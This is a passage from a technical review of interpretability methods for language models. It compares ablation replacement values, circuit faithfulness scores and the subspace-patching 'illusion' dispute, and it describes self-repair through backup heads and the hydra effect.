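| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson found that, for the median component, a better constant would have avoided 67% of the damage from mean ablation, 82% of the damage from resampling and 89% of the damage from zero ablation. Massive activations at the start of the text can't explain the result for zero ablation, because they left the first position, a padding token, unchanged.

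For the median component, optimal and counterfactual ablation do similar damage, but the average damage under optimal ablation is 12% of the average under counterfactual ablation. Some components must therefore have much larger effects under counterfactual ablation than under optimal ablation.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order components by importance. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation probably the best of the earlier methods, because a prompt that shares most of its words with the original leaves little room for contradictions. They therefore take its high correlation with optimal ablation, 0.907, as support for optimal ablation. But the matched prompt depends on the original and can reveal some of its content, so counterfactual ablation is only partial and can't be treated as a ground truth.

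Mean, resample and counterfactual ablation give similar rankings of the components, so the choice among them affects the size of the measured effects more than their order. Zero ablation gives a noticeably different ranking.

Unlike optimal ablation, counterfactual ablation also needs pairs of prompts whose words line up position by position, which isn't possible for some questions. If one prompt begins "Paris is a city" and the other "Paris is not a city", every word after "not" moves by one position, and the experimenter would overwrite the activations for "city" in the first prompt with those for "a" in the second.

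### What changes in the search for circuits

Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is enough to perform a task by ablating everything outside it. Most of the model receives replacement values at once, which creates much more opportunity for spoofing.

Li and Janson searched for circuits made up of *edges*, the connections through which one component's output reaches a particular later component. They counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. With a limit of 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation did 32% less damage than the best one under counterfactual ablation, 62% less than the best under mean ablation, and 88% less than the best under resampling. A small part of the network can therefore account for more of the behaviour than it appears to under the other methods.

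The choice of replacement value also changes how good circuits found by hand appear to be. Researchers had found one for IOI and one for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a phrase like "began in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under the other ablation methods, an automatic search found circuits with fewer edges that did 84–85% less damage than the manual circuit on IOI and 70–84% less on Greater-Than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size improved on the manual ones by only 29% on IOI and 42% on Greater-Than.

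Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, since researchers had studied these tasks thoroughly. If so, the large gaps under the other methods are mostly due to spoofing. But an optimized constant could also make a circuit look better than it is by contributing something useful itself.

### Does the optimal constant only remove the component?

The optimal constant need not be a value that the component naturally produces. It may lie between the natural values, where it indicates that the input could be any of several, or outside them. Li and Janson don't see this as a defect, since nearly any intervention on a component creates an unnatural combination anyway. They also accept that optimal ablation can't remove all spoofing. If a component always gives strong and exact information about the input, every available constant may give later layers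 false information.

To test whether the constants could perform a task by themselves, they optimized constants for random circuits of about the same size as the ones they had found:

| Task | Circuit | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI | Found by search | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than | Random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
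| Greater-Than | Found by search | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

On IOI, the damage of random circuits was 40% lower with optimized constants than with means, but still 15 times that of the circuit found by search. The constants evidently can't do the task without the right components. Li and Janson stopped optimizing after 200 batches for this test instead of the usual 10,000, though in a smaller sample further training made little difference to the random circuits.

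Random circuits are a weak test of whether the constants activate a mechanism that could do the task but normally doesn't. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but consider it small for complex tasks, because a network that kept many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt this, since they take over much of the name movers' work on this same task when those heads are ablated.

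Optimal ablation can also favour self-repair, because it uses the constant that does the least damage. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and two constants both remove that contribution, but later components make up for 0.3 of it under the first constant and none of it under the second. If predictions get worse in proportion to the drop in the logit, the first constant is optimal and the head's measured effect is 0.2. In Redwood Research's dropout example, where module M3 takes over whenever M2 is zero, zero may well be the optimal constant for M2, so M2 would look irrelevant under optimal ablation too.

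By Li and Janson's definition, any damage beyond the minimum is spoofing. In the example with two constants, the extra 0.3 from the second constant would count as spoofing, even though that constant better estimates what the head normally contributes. Optimal ablation therefore measures how replaceable a component is, which can differ from how much the model uses it.

The low damage under optimal ablation on IOI could therefore come from less spoofing, more self-repair, or both. Li and Janson measured only the final predictions, so their results don't show which.

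One alternative is to train a network with dropout, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Zero ablation then causes little spoofing. But Li and Janson point out that training with dropout changes the network under study and favors spreading each computation over many components.

### How far published conclusions depend on the replacement

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before patching: adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words, and swapping those words for similar ones. They found that the two methods can identify different components as important, and they recommend swapping words because noise can push the model off-distribution.

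Li and Janson found similar differences when they compared noise with optimized constants in *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching for locating stored facts. The model reads a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The experimenter corrupts the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", restores the original output of some layers, and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" this recovers.

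In GPT-2 XL, restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability when the corruption was noise. With an optimized constant, the maximum was 42.6%, for layers 30 to 34. But for groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was lower with the constant (1.7%) than with noise (7.0%). The measured effect was therefore spread thinly over many layers with noise and concentrated in a few with the constant.

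The choice of replacement value also affects a claim about where MLP blocks retrieve facts. With noise, restoring five MLP blocks at only the subject's last token recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all the subject's tokens, which fits the idea that the last token is special for recalling facts. With the optimized constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, which suggests that the earlier tokens matter more than researchers thought.

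However, Li and Janson chose the constant to maximise the model's performance *after* the restoration. This favours high recovery, so the high peak is weaker evidence than the low figures for layers 15 to 23 and for the last subject token.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed replacing a neuron's activation with another constant, its most common value, which is the peak of its distribution. They compared this *peak ablation* with zero, mean and resample ablation in language and vision models. Each method did the least damage in some settings, and resampling usually did the most damage.

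#### Scores for circuits

The *faithfulness* of a circuit is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the experimenter ablates everything else. For IOI, the usual score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favour of the right name is larger in the circuit than in the full model.

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their IOI circuit, but Miller and colleagues found that this score depends heavily on the ablation method. Resampling gave clearly lower scores than mean ablation when they ablated whole components, but the difference was not statistically significant when they ablated edges. The score also rose steadily with the number of sentences in the average, possibly because an average over few sentences still contains traces of their particular names, which would be a form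 of spoofing.

Other choices also mattered. Ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating whole components, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than sparing the positions the circuit uses. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives $2/2.25$, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. In Miller and colleagues' data, the second method gave substantially higher scores, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

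On one view, the replacement value partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. One example is a tiny transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges supplies an attention head with the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, and the edge is not counted as part of the circuit, but under zero ablation the information is lost and the edge is needed.

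An earlier study compared three automatic search methods with a reference circuit. The circuit was based on zero ablation, but the methods used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on resampling and had all three methods work with edges, each method recovered it perfectly.

This also affects how to read Li and Janson's figure for zero ablation. Some of the damage that a better constant avoids comes from losing a component's fixed contribution. That contribution contains no information about the input, but a researcher might still count it as part of the component's function.

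#### A study that repeated its experiments with means

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions. For each task, they ranked components by estimated importance on each prompt, then set to zero those that ranked highly on many prompts.

The main conclusions of the first version, from May 2026, were that ablating a task's shared components usually lowers accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size, and that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are mostly not specific to one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99 percentage points, and so did removing another task's circuit, on average.

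A revised version repeated the experiments with mean ablation and added circuits of individual neurons. The table shows averages over five models and six tasks for two methods of ranking components, EAP-IG and RelP. *Necessity* is how much more accuracy is lost from ablating the circuit than from ablating a random set, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The *specificity gap* is how many more points a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating other tasks' circuits.

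| Circuit | Ranking method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Gap, zero | Gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both original conclusions still held, as did the new finding that circuits of neurons are much more specific to their tasks. Some individual results changed more than the averages did. For neuron circuits ranked by RelP, necessity fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its instruction-tuned version.

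The study's conclusions may have been so stable because both measures compare two ablations that use the same kind of replacement. Damage that the replacement does in both cases tends to cancel out. This cancellation doesn't happen when measuring the size of a single effect, as in Li and Janson's comparison.

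## When does an unnatural internal state mislead the experimenter?

Whether an unnatural internal state misleads the experimenter depends on what they conclude from it. Grant and colleagues found that common interventions often push activations away from natural ones, and they distinguish two kinds of divergence. Divergence is *harmless* if it lies in directions that don't affect later computation. It is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway* (a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural inputs) or if it changes the network's behaviour only in contexts that the experimenter didn't test.

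### Directions that later layers ignore

Suppose the next step of the network multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. The *null space* of $W$ contains every vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector leaves the result unchanged, however far it moves the activation from its natural values:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

Grant and colleagues extend this to the rest of the network. If $\psi$ is the computation after the patched layer and $X$ is a set of activations, the *behavioural null space* contains every vector $v$ for which $\psi(x + v) = \psi(x)$ for all $x$ in $X$.

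A divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only part of what a number encodes. Suppose they use only the sign of $b$, and $b$ rises and falls with another number $a$. Some natural inputs give $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and others give $(5, 5)$. Patching $b$ from the first kind of input into the second gives $(5, 1)$. No natural input produces this pair, but $b$ is still positive, so the output stays the same.

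Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Adding a vector in the null space of $W$ to an activation doesn't affect the result of multiplying by $W$, because the changes to the individual products cancel out. But those changes could invalidate a claim about a single connection. Similarly, a patch that leaves the final output unchanged may still alter an intermediate layer. And to show that the network ignores a direction, an experimenter has to move the activation along it, even if this causes a divergence. Grant and colleagues therefore argue that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

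### Reaching the right answer by an unnatural route

Grant and colleagues illustrate pernicious divergence with a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. An activation with four numbers feeds three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network answers A if the score $s = u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ is positive, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, called case 1 and case 2.

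The experimenter tries to turn B into A with mean-difference patching, which adds the average A activation minus the average B activation:

$$\delta = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) - (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$$

| Activation | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
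| B, case 1 | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, plus $\delta$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes the answer to A in both cases. In case 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. In case 2 it works through $u_1$, which also responds to natural A inputs.

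Someone who wants to steer the network could correctly report that adding $\delta$ produces the answer A. But the experiment doesn't show that the network normally recognizes A by moving along $\delta$. The outputs alone don't reveal this problem, and the score is even higher in case 1 than in case 2.

### Changes that appear only in another context

A patch can also appear to work perfectly until the context changes. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a number $v$ that depends on the context and not on the patched activation. The network now gives the answer with the highest of three scores, choosing the first in alphabetical order if there is a tie:

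$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1$$

For the patched activation in case 1, $u_3$ is 0.5 and the other units are 0, so the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and $v - 0.5$. The network outputs A when $v$ is at most 0.75 and C when $v$ is higher. On natural inputs, $u_3$ is 0, so $y_C$ is $v - 1$ and the network can output C only when $v$ exceeds 1.25. (Grant and colleagues use a more cautious limit of 1.) When $v$ is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch therefore produces C, which no natural A or B input would produce in the same context.

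An experimenter who tested only contexts with $v$ below 0.75 would see the patch succeed every time. The hidden unit would already be active in those tests, but it would not change the answer.

### The dispute over patching a single direction

Hidden pathways are at the centre of a dispute about *subspace patching*, which replaces only part of a component's activation. To patch a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the experimenter moves the activation $h$ along $v$ until it matches the activation $h'$ from another input in that direction:

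$$\hat{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search trains a direction $v$ so that patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that $v$ may have this effect even if the model doesn't normally use it.

For the patch to work, the activations must differ along $v$, and moving along $v$ must affect the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that $v$ can get these properties from two unrelated directions. One, called *disconnected*, varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The other, called *dormant*, could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

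Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ carries the signal. Take an input of 1, whose hidden state is $(1, 0, 1)$, and patch it from an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The result is

$$\hat{h} = (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

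The output is exactly what it would be if the input had been 5, but $h_3$ still has its old value. The difference in $h_1$ has made $h_2$ nonzero, which never happens naturally.

#### The experiment on GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the IOI task. In GPT-2 small, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in later layers use this signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the hidden neurons of this MLP block and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

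The MLP block has 3,072 hidden neurons, whose activations pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on later computation. The residual stream has no such clear boundary, so a direction there counted as readable if it could affect where the three name movers attend.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's logit difference in favour of the correct name. A value of 100% means the average difference fell to zero, and a negative value means the patch increased it.

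| What was patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, patching the trained direction, the direction without its unreadable part, or the whole activation has similar effects. In the MLP block, patching the trained direction has a large effect, but removing its unreadable part eliminates most of that effect, and replacing the whole activation has almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch creates a route through the MLP block that the model doesn't normally use. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which suggests that such directions exist whether or not the block has learned anything about the task.

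#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information. Natural activations vary in many directions, including some that don't affect later layers, so even a faithful direction will usually have a component with no effect on those layers.

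They support this by applying the test to $h_3$, the real signal in the copying network. The readable part of its direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, or 20% of the way to 5, so the test appears to reject the real signal.

This calculation uses the shortened vector, but the usual patch uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector to that length raises the output to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because this network's output depends only on the direction $(0, 2, 1)$, so any patch that matches the other input along that direction reproduces the other input's output. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test distinguishes real signals from dormant pathways.

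Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their replication, a direction in the residual stream changed it about 70% of the time. They add that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

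Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely changes the answer because several usually contribute to the same signal. Three components with an effect like this one would be enough to change the answer. A 46.7% reduction is therefore substantial for one MLP block, even though it seldom changes the answer.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on stored facts in GPT-2 XL, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction only has to produce one answer and probably won't work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the IOI result, which came from test sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

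#### Could the MLP block contain two signals that cancel out?

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the MLP block contains two signals about the names' order that normally cancel out. Patching the whole block would change both signals, while patching one direction would change only one.

Grant and colleagues give an example of how this could mislead. A network's decision depends on the sign of

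$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 0.5h_3 + 0.5h_4$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs, so only $h_3$ and $h_4$ determine the decision. One input gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, and another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ from the second into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y = -1$. The patch exactly reproduces the second input's output, although $h_2$ never influences natural decisions.

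Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in the MLP block. Two strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly, and they argue that the same would have to happen in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. But they admit that they have no definition of the true explanation by which to judge the two accounts.

Later work explains why training tends to find such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, split the difference between two activations into perpendicular parts. For small changes, patching each part separately gives effects that roughly sum to that of patching everything at once:

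$$\text{effect of whole} \approx \text{effect of part} + \text{effect of rest}$$

If the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. If this approximation held for the MLP block in GPT-2 small, patching everything except the trained direction would have an effect of about $-8 - 46.7 = -55\%$.

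Distributed alignment search usually rewards any increase in the probability of the intended answer, so it favours parts of a state whose effects the rest of the state would counteract. In a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last state before the output had three times the effect of patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input rather than maximize the effect. In the last state before the output, this removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

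This explains why a larger effect alone is not evidence for a better explanation, but it leaves open whether the cancelling parts form a mechanism the model uses, which matters only for some claims. Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful direction patch is not enough to show that a component normally carries the information. Wu and colleagues are right that an unreadable part does not by itself make a direction spurious.

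Activating a dormant pathway may be acceptable in model editing, where the purpose is to change the model. Makelov and colleagues found that ROME, a method that changes a stored fact by editing an MLP block's weights, behaves much like a direction patch in many layers. Such an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

### Which states an experiment reaches

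Some explanations differ only in what they predict for unnatural states, so experimenters who avoid those states altogether can't tell these explanations apart. Kadu and colleagues analyse this problem using *reachable states*, the combinations of component outputs that a set of interventions produces. A reachable state need not occur on any natural input.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number summarizes each head's output. B normally copies A, so $b = a$, and both are 0 in the undamaged run. Patching A alone reaches only states of the form $(a, a)$, because B responds. Patching B alone reaches only states of the form $(0, b)$. Now take two explanations of how the model's output depends on the two heads:

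$$f(a, b) = a + b, \qquad g(a, b) = a + b + a(b - a)$$

The extra term in $g$ is 0 whenever $b = a$ or $a = 0$, so no experiment that patches one head at a time can distinguish the two explanations. Natural inputs can't distinguish them either, since $b = a$ on all of them. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to create a state that never occurs naturally. For example, setting $a$ to 1 while holding $b$ at 0 gives an output of 1 under $f$ and 0 under $g$.

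Kadu and colleagues consider explanations in the form of polynomials and prove that the terms single patches can miss depend on how A's output reaches B. If B depends linearly on A, as here, single patches can miss terms as simple as a product of two outputs. In the idealized normalization steps they analyse, single patches can miss only terms of degree 5 or higher, and in the softmax connection single patches cannot miss any polynomial term.

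The problem grows with the number of components. For $k$ components with linear connections, a polynomial of degree 3 has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ independent coefficients, but single patches determine only $3k + 1$ combinations of them. This leaves 3 of 10 dimensions (30%) undetermined with two components, and 40 of 56 (71%) with five.

The results for real models were less absolute. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the degree-3 polynomials in every run, because real connections are never exactly linear. But in 171 runs, patching both layers together made the interaction that a linear approximation would hide more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as single patches did.

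#### Does a head's effect carry over?

These interactions matter when a researcher measures one head's effect and reuses the number to predict what happens after another head changes. Kadu and colleagues propose measuring directly whether the effect carries over. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the experimenter sets A's output to $u$ and B's to $v$, with 0 standing for the undamaged output. Their *transport contrast* is

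$$T = \big[Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)\big] - \big[Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)\big]$$

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect when A is undamaged. If the two effects are equal, $T$ is 0. An experimenter who patches only one component at a time never measures $Y(u, v)$ or $Y(u, 0)$, because B responds when A changes.

In the IOI circuit, A was one of four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and B was a name mover. In the median run, changing A altered B's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over the tested states). The largest change for a single state in each run had a median of 17.4% across runs.

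A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes in all eight sentence patterns. However, a planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the result as exploratory. They could not have replaced the extra runs with a model fitted to single patches, because polynomials fitted this way predicted $T$ with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting 0.

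The experiment fixed the name mover's output, so it didn't test whether A changes that output, the mechanism Wang and colleagues had proposed. In the tested states, the two heads' outputs had nearly additive effects on the logit difference. More generally, patching shows how the model's output responds in the states an experiment reaches. Extending the result to other states requires further runs or an assumption about how the components interact. Which explanations remain possible also depends on the coordinates and kinds of explanation the researcher considers.

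### Remedies and their limits

One proposed remedy is to move a patched activation back to the nearest natural one. In the network with classes A and B, Grant and colleagues project it onto the *convex hull* of the natural A activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hidden unit $u_3$ then no longer activates, and the patch no longer changes the answer to A. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the original effect.

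But the projection moves both patched activations to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two natural A activations. All three hidden units are inactive at that point, so the network classifies the average of class A as B. The projection therefore also removes the effect in case 2, where the patch worked through a natural unit. A weighted average of natural states can be a state that no input produces, so the test is inconclusive here.

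Grant and colleagues also describe a check for harmful divergence. It finds natural activations near the patched one, fits a flat surface through them and projects the patched activation onto it. It then adds the difference between the patched and projected activations to a range of natural activations. If the output doesn't change, the check classifies the divergence as harmless.

The check's result depends on which output the experimenter monitors. If the check uses the small network's four natural activations, it flags the divergence in both cases when the experimenter monitors the score. When the experimenter monitors only the predicted class, it flags case 2 but passes case 1, which has the hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues warn that the check is only approximate, especially where dormant changes are possible.

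#### Training patches to stay close to natural states

The *counterfactual latent loss* keeps patched activations closer to natural ones while the experimenter searches for a direction. For each patched activation $\hat{h}$, the method finds natural activations that encode the values the patch should produce, and averages them to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$. It then penalizes distance from the target and rewards pointing in the same direction:

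$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

A version of this loss produced the lower divergence in the artificial ten-class task described earlier, without reducing accuracy. Grant and colleagues also tested the learned directions on classes not used in training. Directions trained with the loss did better than those trained only to produce the right answers. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

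They also added the loss to distributed alignment search in a 7-billion-parameter language model. With a small weight on the loss, divergence fell and accuracy stayed about the same. The dataset contained few natural examples with the required combinations of values, so they had to generate suitable inputs. Generating such inputs could be difficult for variables that rarely vary independently.

The loss reduces all divergence, including harmless divergence. Grant and colleagues note that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The loss also uses an average as its target, which can cause the same problem as projection. In the small network, the target for class A would be $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which the network classifies as B.

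#### Reporting and further tests

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence in directions that later layers use, and repeating interventions in different contexts. They also suggest checking which ReLU units are active after a patch but inactive on natural inputs. This check would reveal $u_3$ in case 1, but it would miss the example with cancelling signals, which contains no ReLU units.

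Kadu and colleagues recommend recording the internal states that an experiment reaches as well as the outputs. When they compared single and joint patches that covered different ranges of values, 105 of 185 runs seemed to contain an interaction that joint patching detected less well. After they matched the ranges, only 9 did.

The papers on subspace patching suggest further checks for learned directions. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where earlier components can't bypass the patched activation at that token position, and confirming which components write and read the direction. Wu and colleagues recommend training the direction on many examples and testing it on others. Tanyel and Ayvaz compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place.

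None of these checks can rule out dormant changes, because nobody can test every context. Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for deciding whether a divergence is harmful to a given claim, and that any divergence outside the null space could be harmful. They still think large enough sets of test interventions will suffice for many practical projects, though not for a complete account of how a network works.

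## How much does a network make up for a removed component?

In published measurements, a network makes up for anywhere from about a quarter of a removed component's contribution to more than all of it, depending on the model, the component and the input. Nearly all of these measurements compare an ablation's direct effect with its total effect.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads in their IOI circuit. They checked because most kinds of head in the circuit existed in several copies. When they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

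Wang and colleagues then repeated their search for heads that write directly towards the correct name, this time with the name movers ablated. They found new heads doing this, and called the eight with the largest direct influence backup name mover heads.

These eight heads behaved differently from one another before the ablation. Four closely resembled name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads sometimes move names in the undamaged model on more general text.

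To measure the handover, Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers on four samples of 96 prompts and added up each group of heads' direct contributions to the logit difference. The fourth row is the total minus the heads' contributions.

| Source of the contribution | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
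| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The network therefore restored about 89% of what the name movers had contributed. Only half of this came from the backup heads. The other half came from the remaining 133 heads, which together had worked against the correct name and now supported it. This group includes two *negative name mover heads*, which lower the logit of the name they attend to.

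The backups respond gradually to the loss. Gong and colleagues also shrank the name movers' outputs by a quarter at a time. With each step, ablating a backup head did more damage, from 0.05 with the name movers intact to 0.10 with them fully removed. Ablating randomly chosen heads did not become more damaging.

To test whether the backups' response affects the answer, they ablated the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, so the rest of the network must have made up for much of the frozen response.

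The drop of 0.28 is 11% of the original logit difference, about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues found. The two experiments used different replacement values and prompt sets, so both figures could be correct.

### The hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated whole attention or MLP layers at the last token. They measured the logit of the undamaged model's most likely next token, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

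The researchers had been planning to automate ablation studies when they noticed that direct and total effects were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. The total effect was usually smaller, so something after the ablated layer had to be pushing the logit back up.

To locate it, they compared direct contributions before and after each ablation:

1. Run the model normally and calculate how much each layer contributes directly to the logit.
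2. Run the same prompt with one layer's output replaced by its output on another prompt, and calculate every layer's direct contribution again.
3. Repeat step 2 with 15 alternative prompts and average the results.
4. Subtract the contributions in step 1 from the averages.

Ablating a layer can't change the layers before it, and it reduces that layer's contribution to the logit to about zero on average. Any change in the later layers' contributions is a response to the ablation. In McGrath and colleagues' example prompts, one later attention layer contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers that had been lowering the logit now lowered it less. They named the later attention layer's increased contribution the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

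They then measured the whole response for every layer and prompt. If $d_l$ is the direct contribution of layer $l$ in the normal run and $d'_l$ its contribution after the ablation of layer $m$, the compensation is

$$\mathrm{CE}_m = \sum_{l \text{ after } m} (d'_l - d_l)$$

where the sum covers both attention and MLP layers. For each ablated attention layer, they fitted a straight line that predicts the compensation on a prompt from the layer's original contribution on that prompt.

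The fit was best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictably the later layers compensated. The slope of the line measures how much of the loss they made up, and it was below 1 for every layer after layer 13. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if a layer had contributed 2 logits, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

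After ablations early in the network, more of the compensation came from changes in later attention layers than in MLP layers. By layer 22 the MLP layers contributed more, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they had before the ablation.

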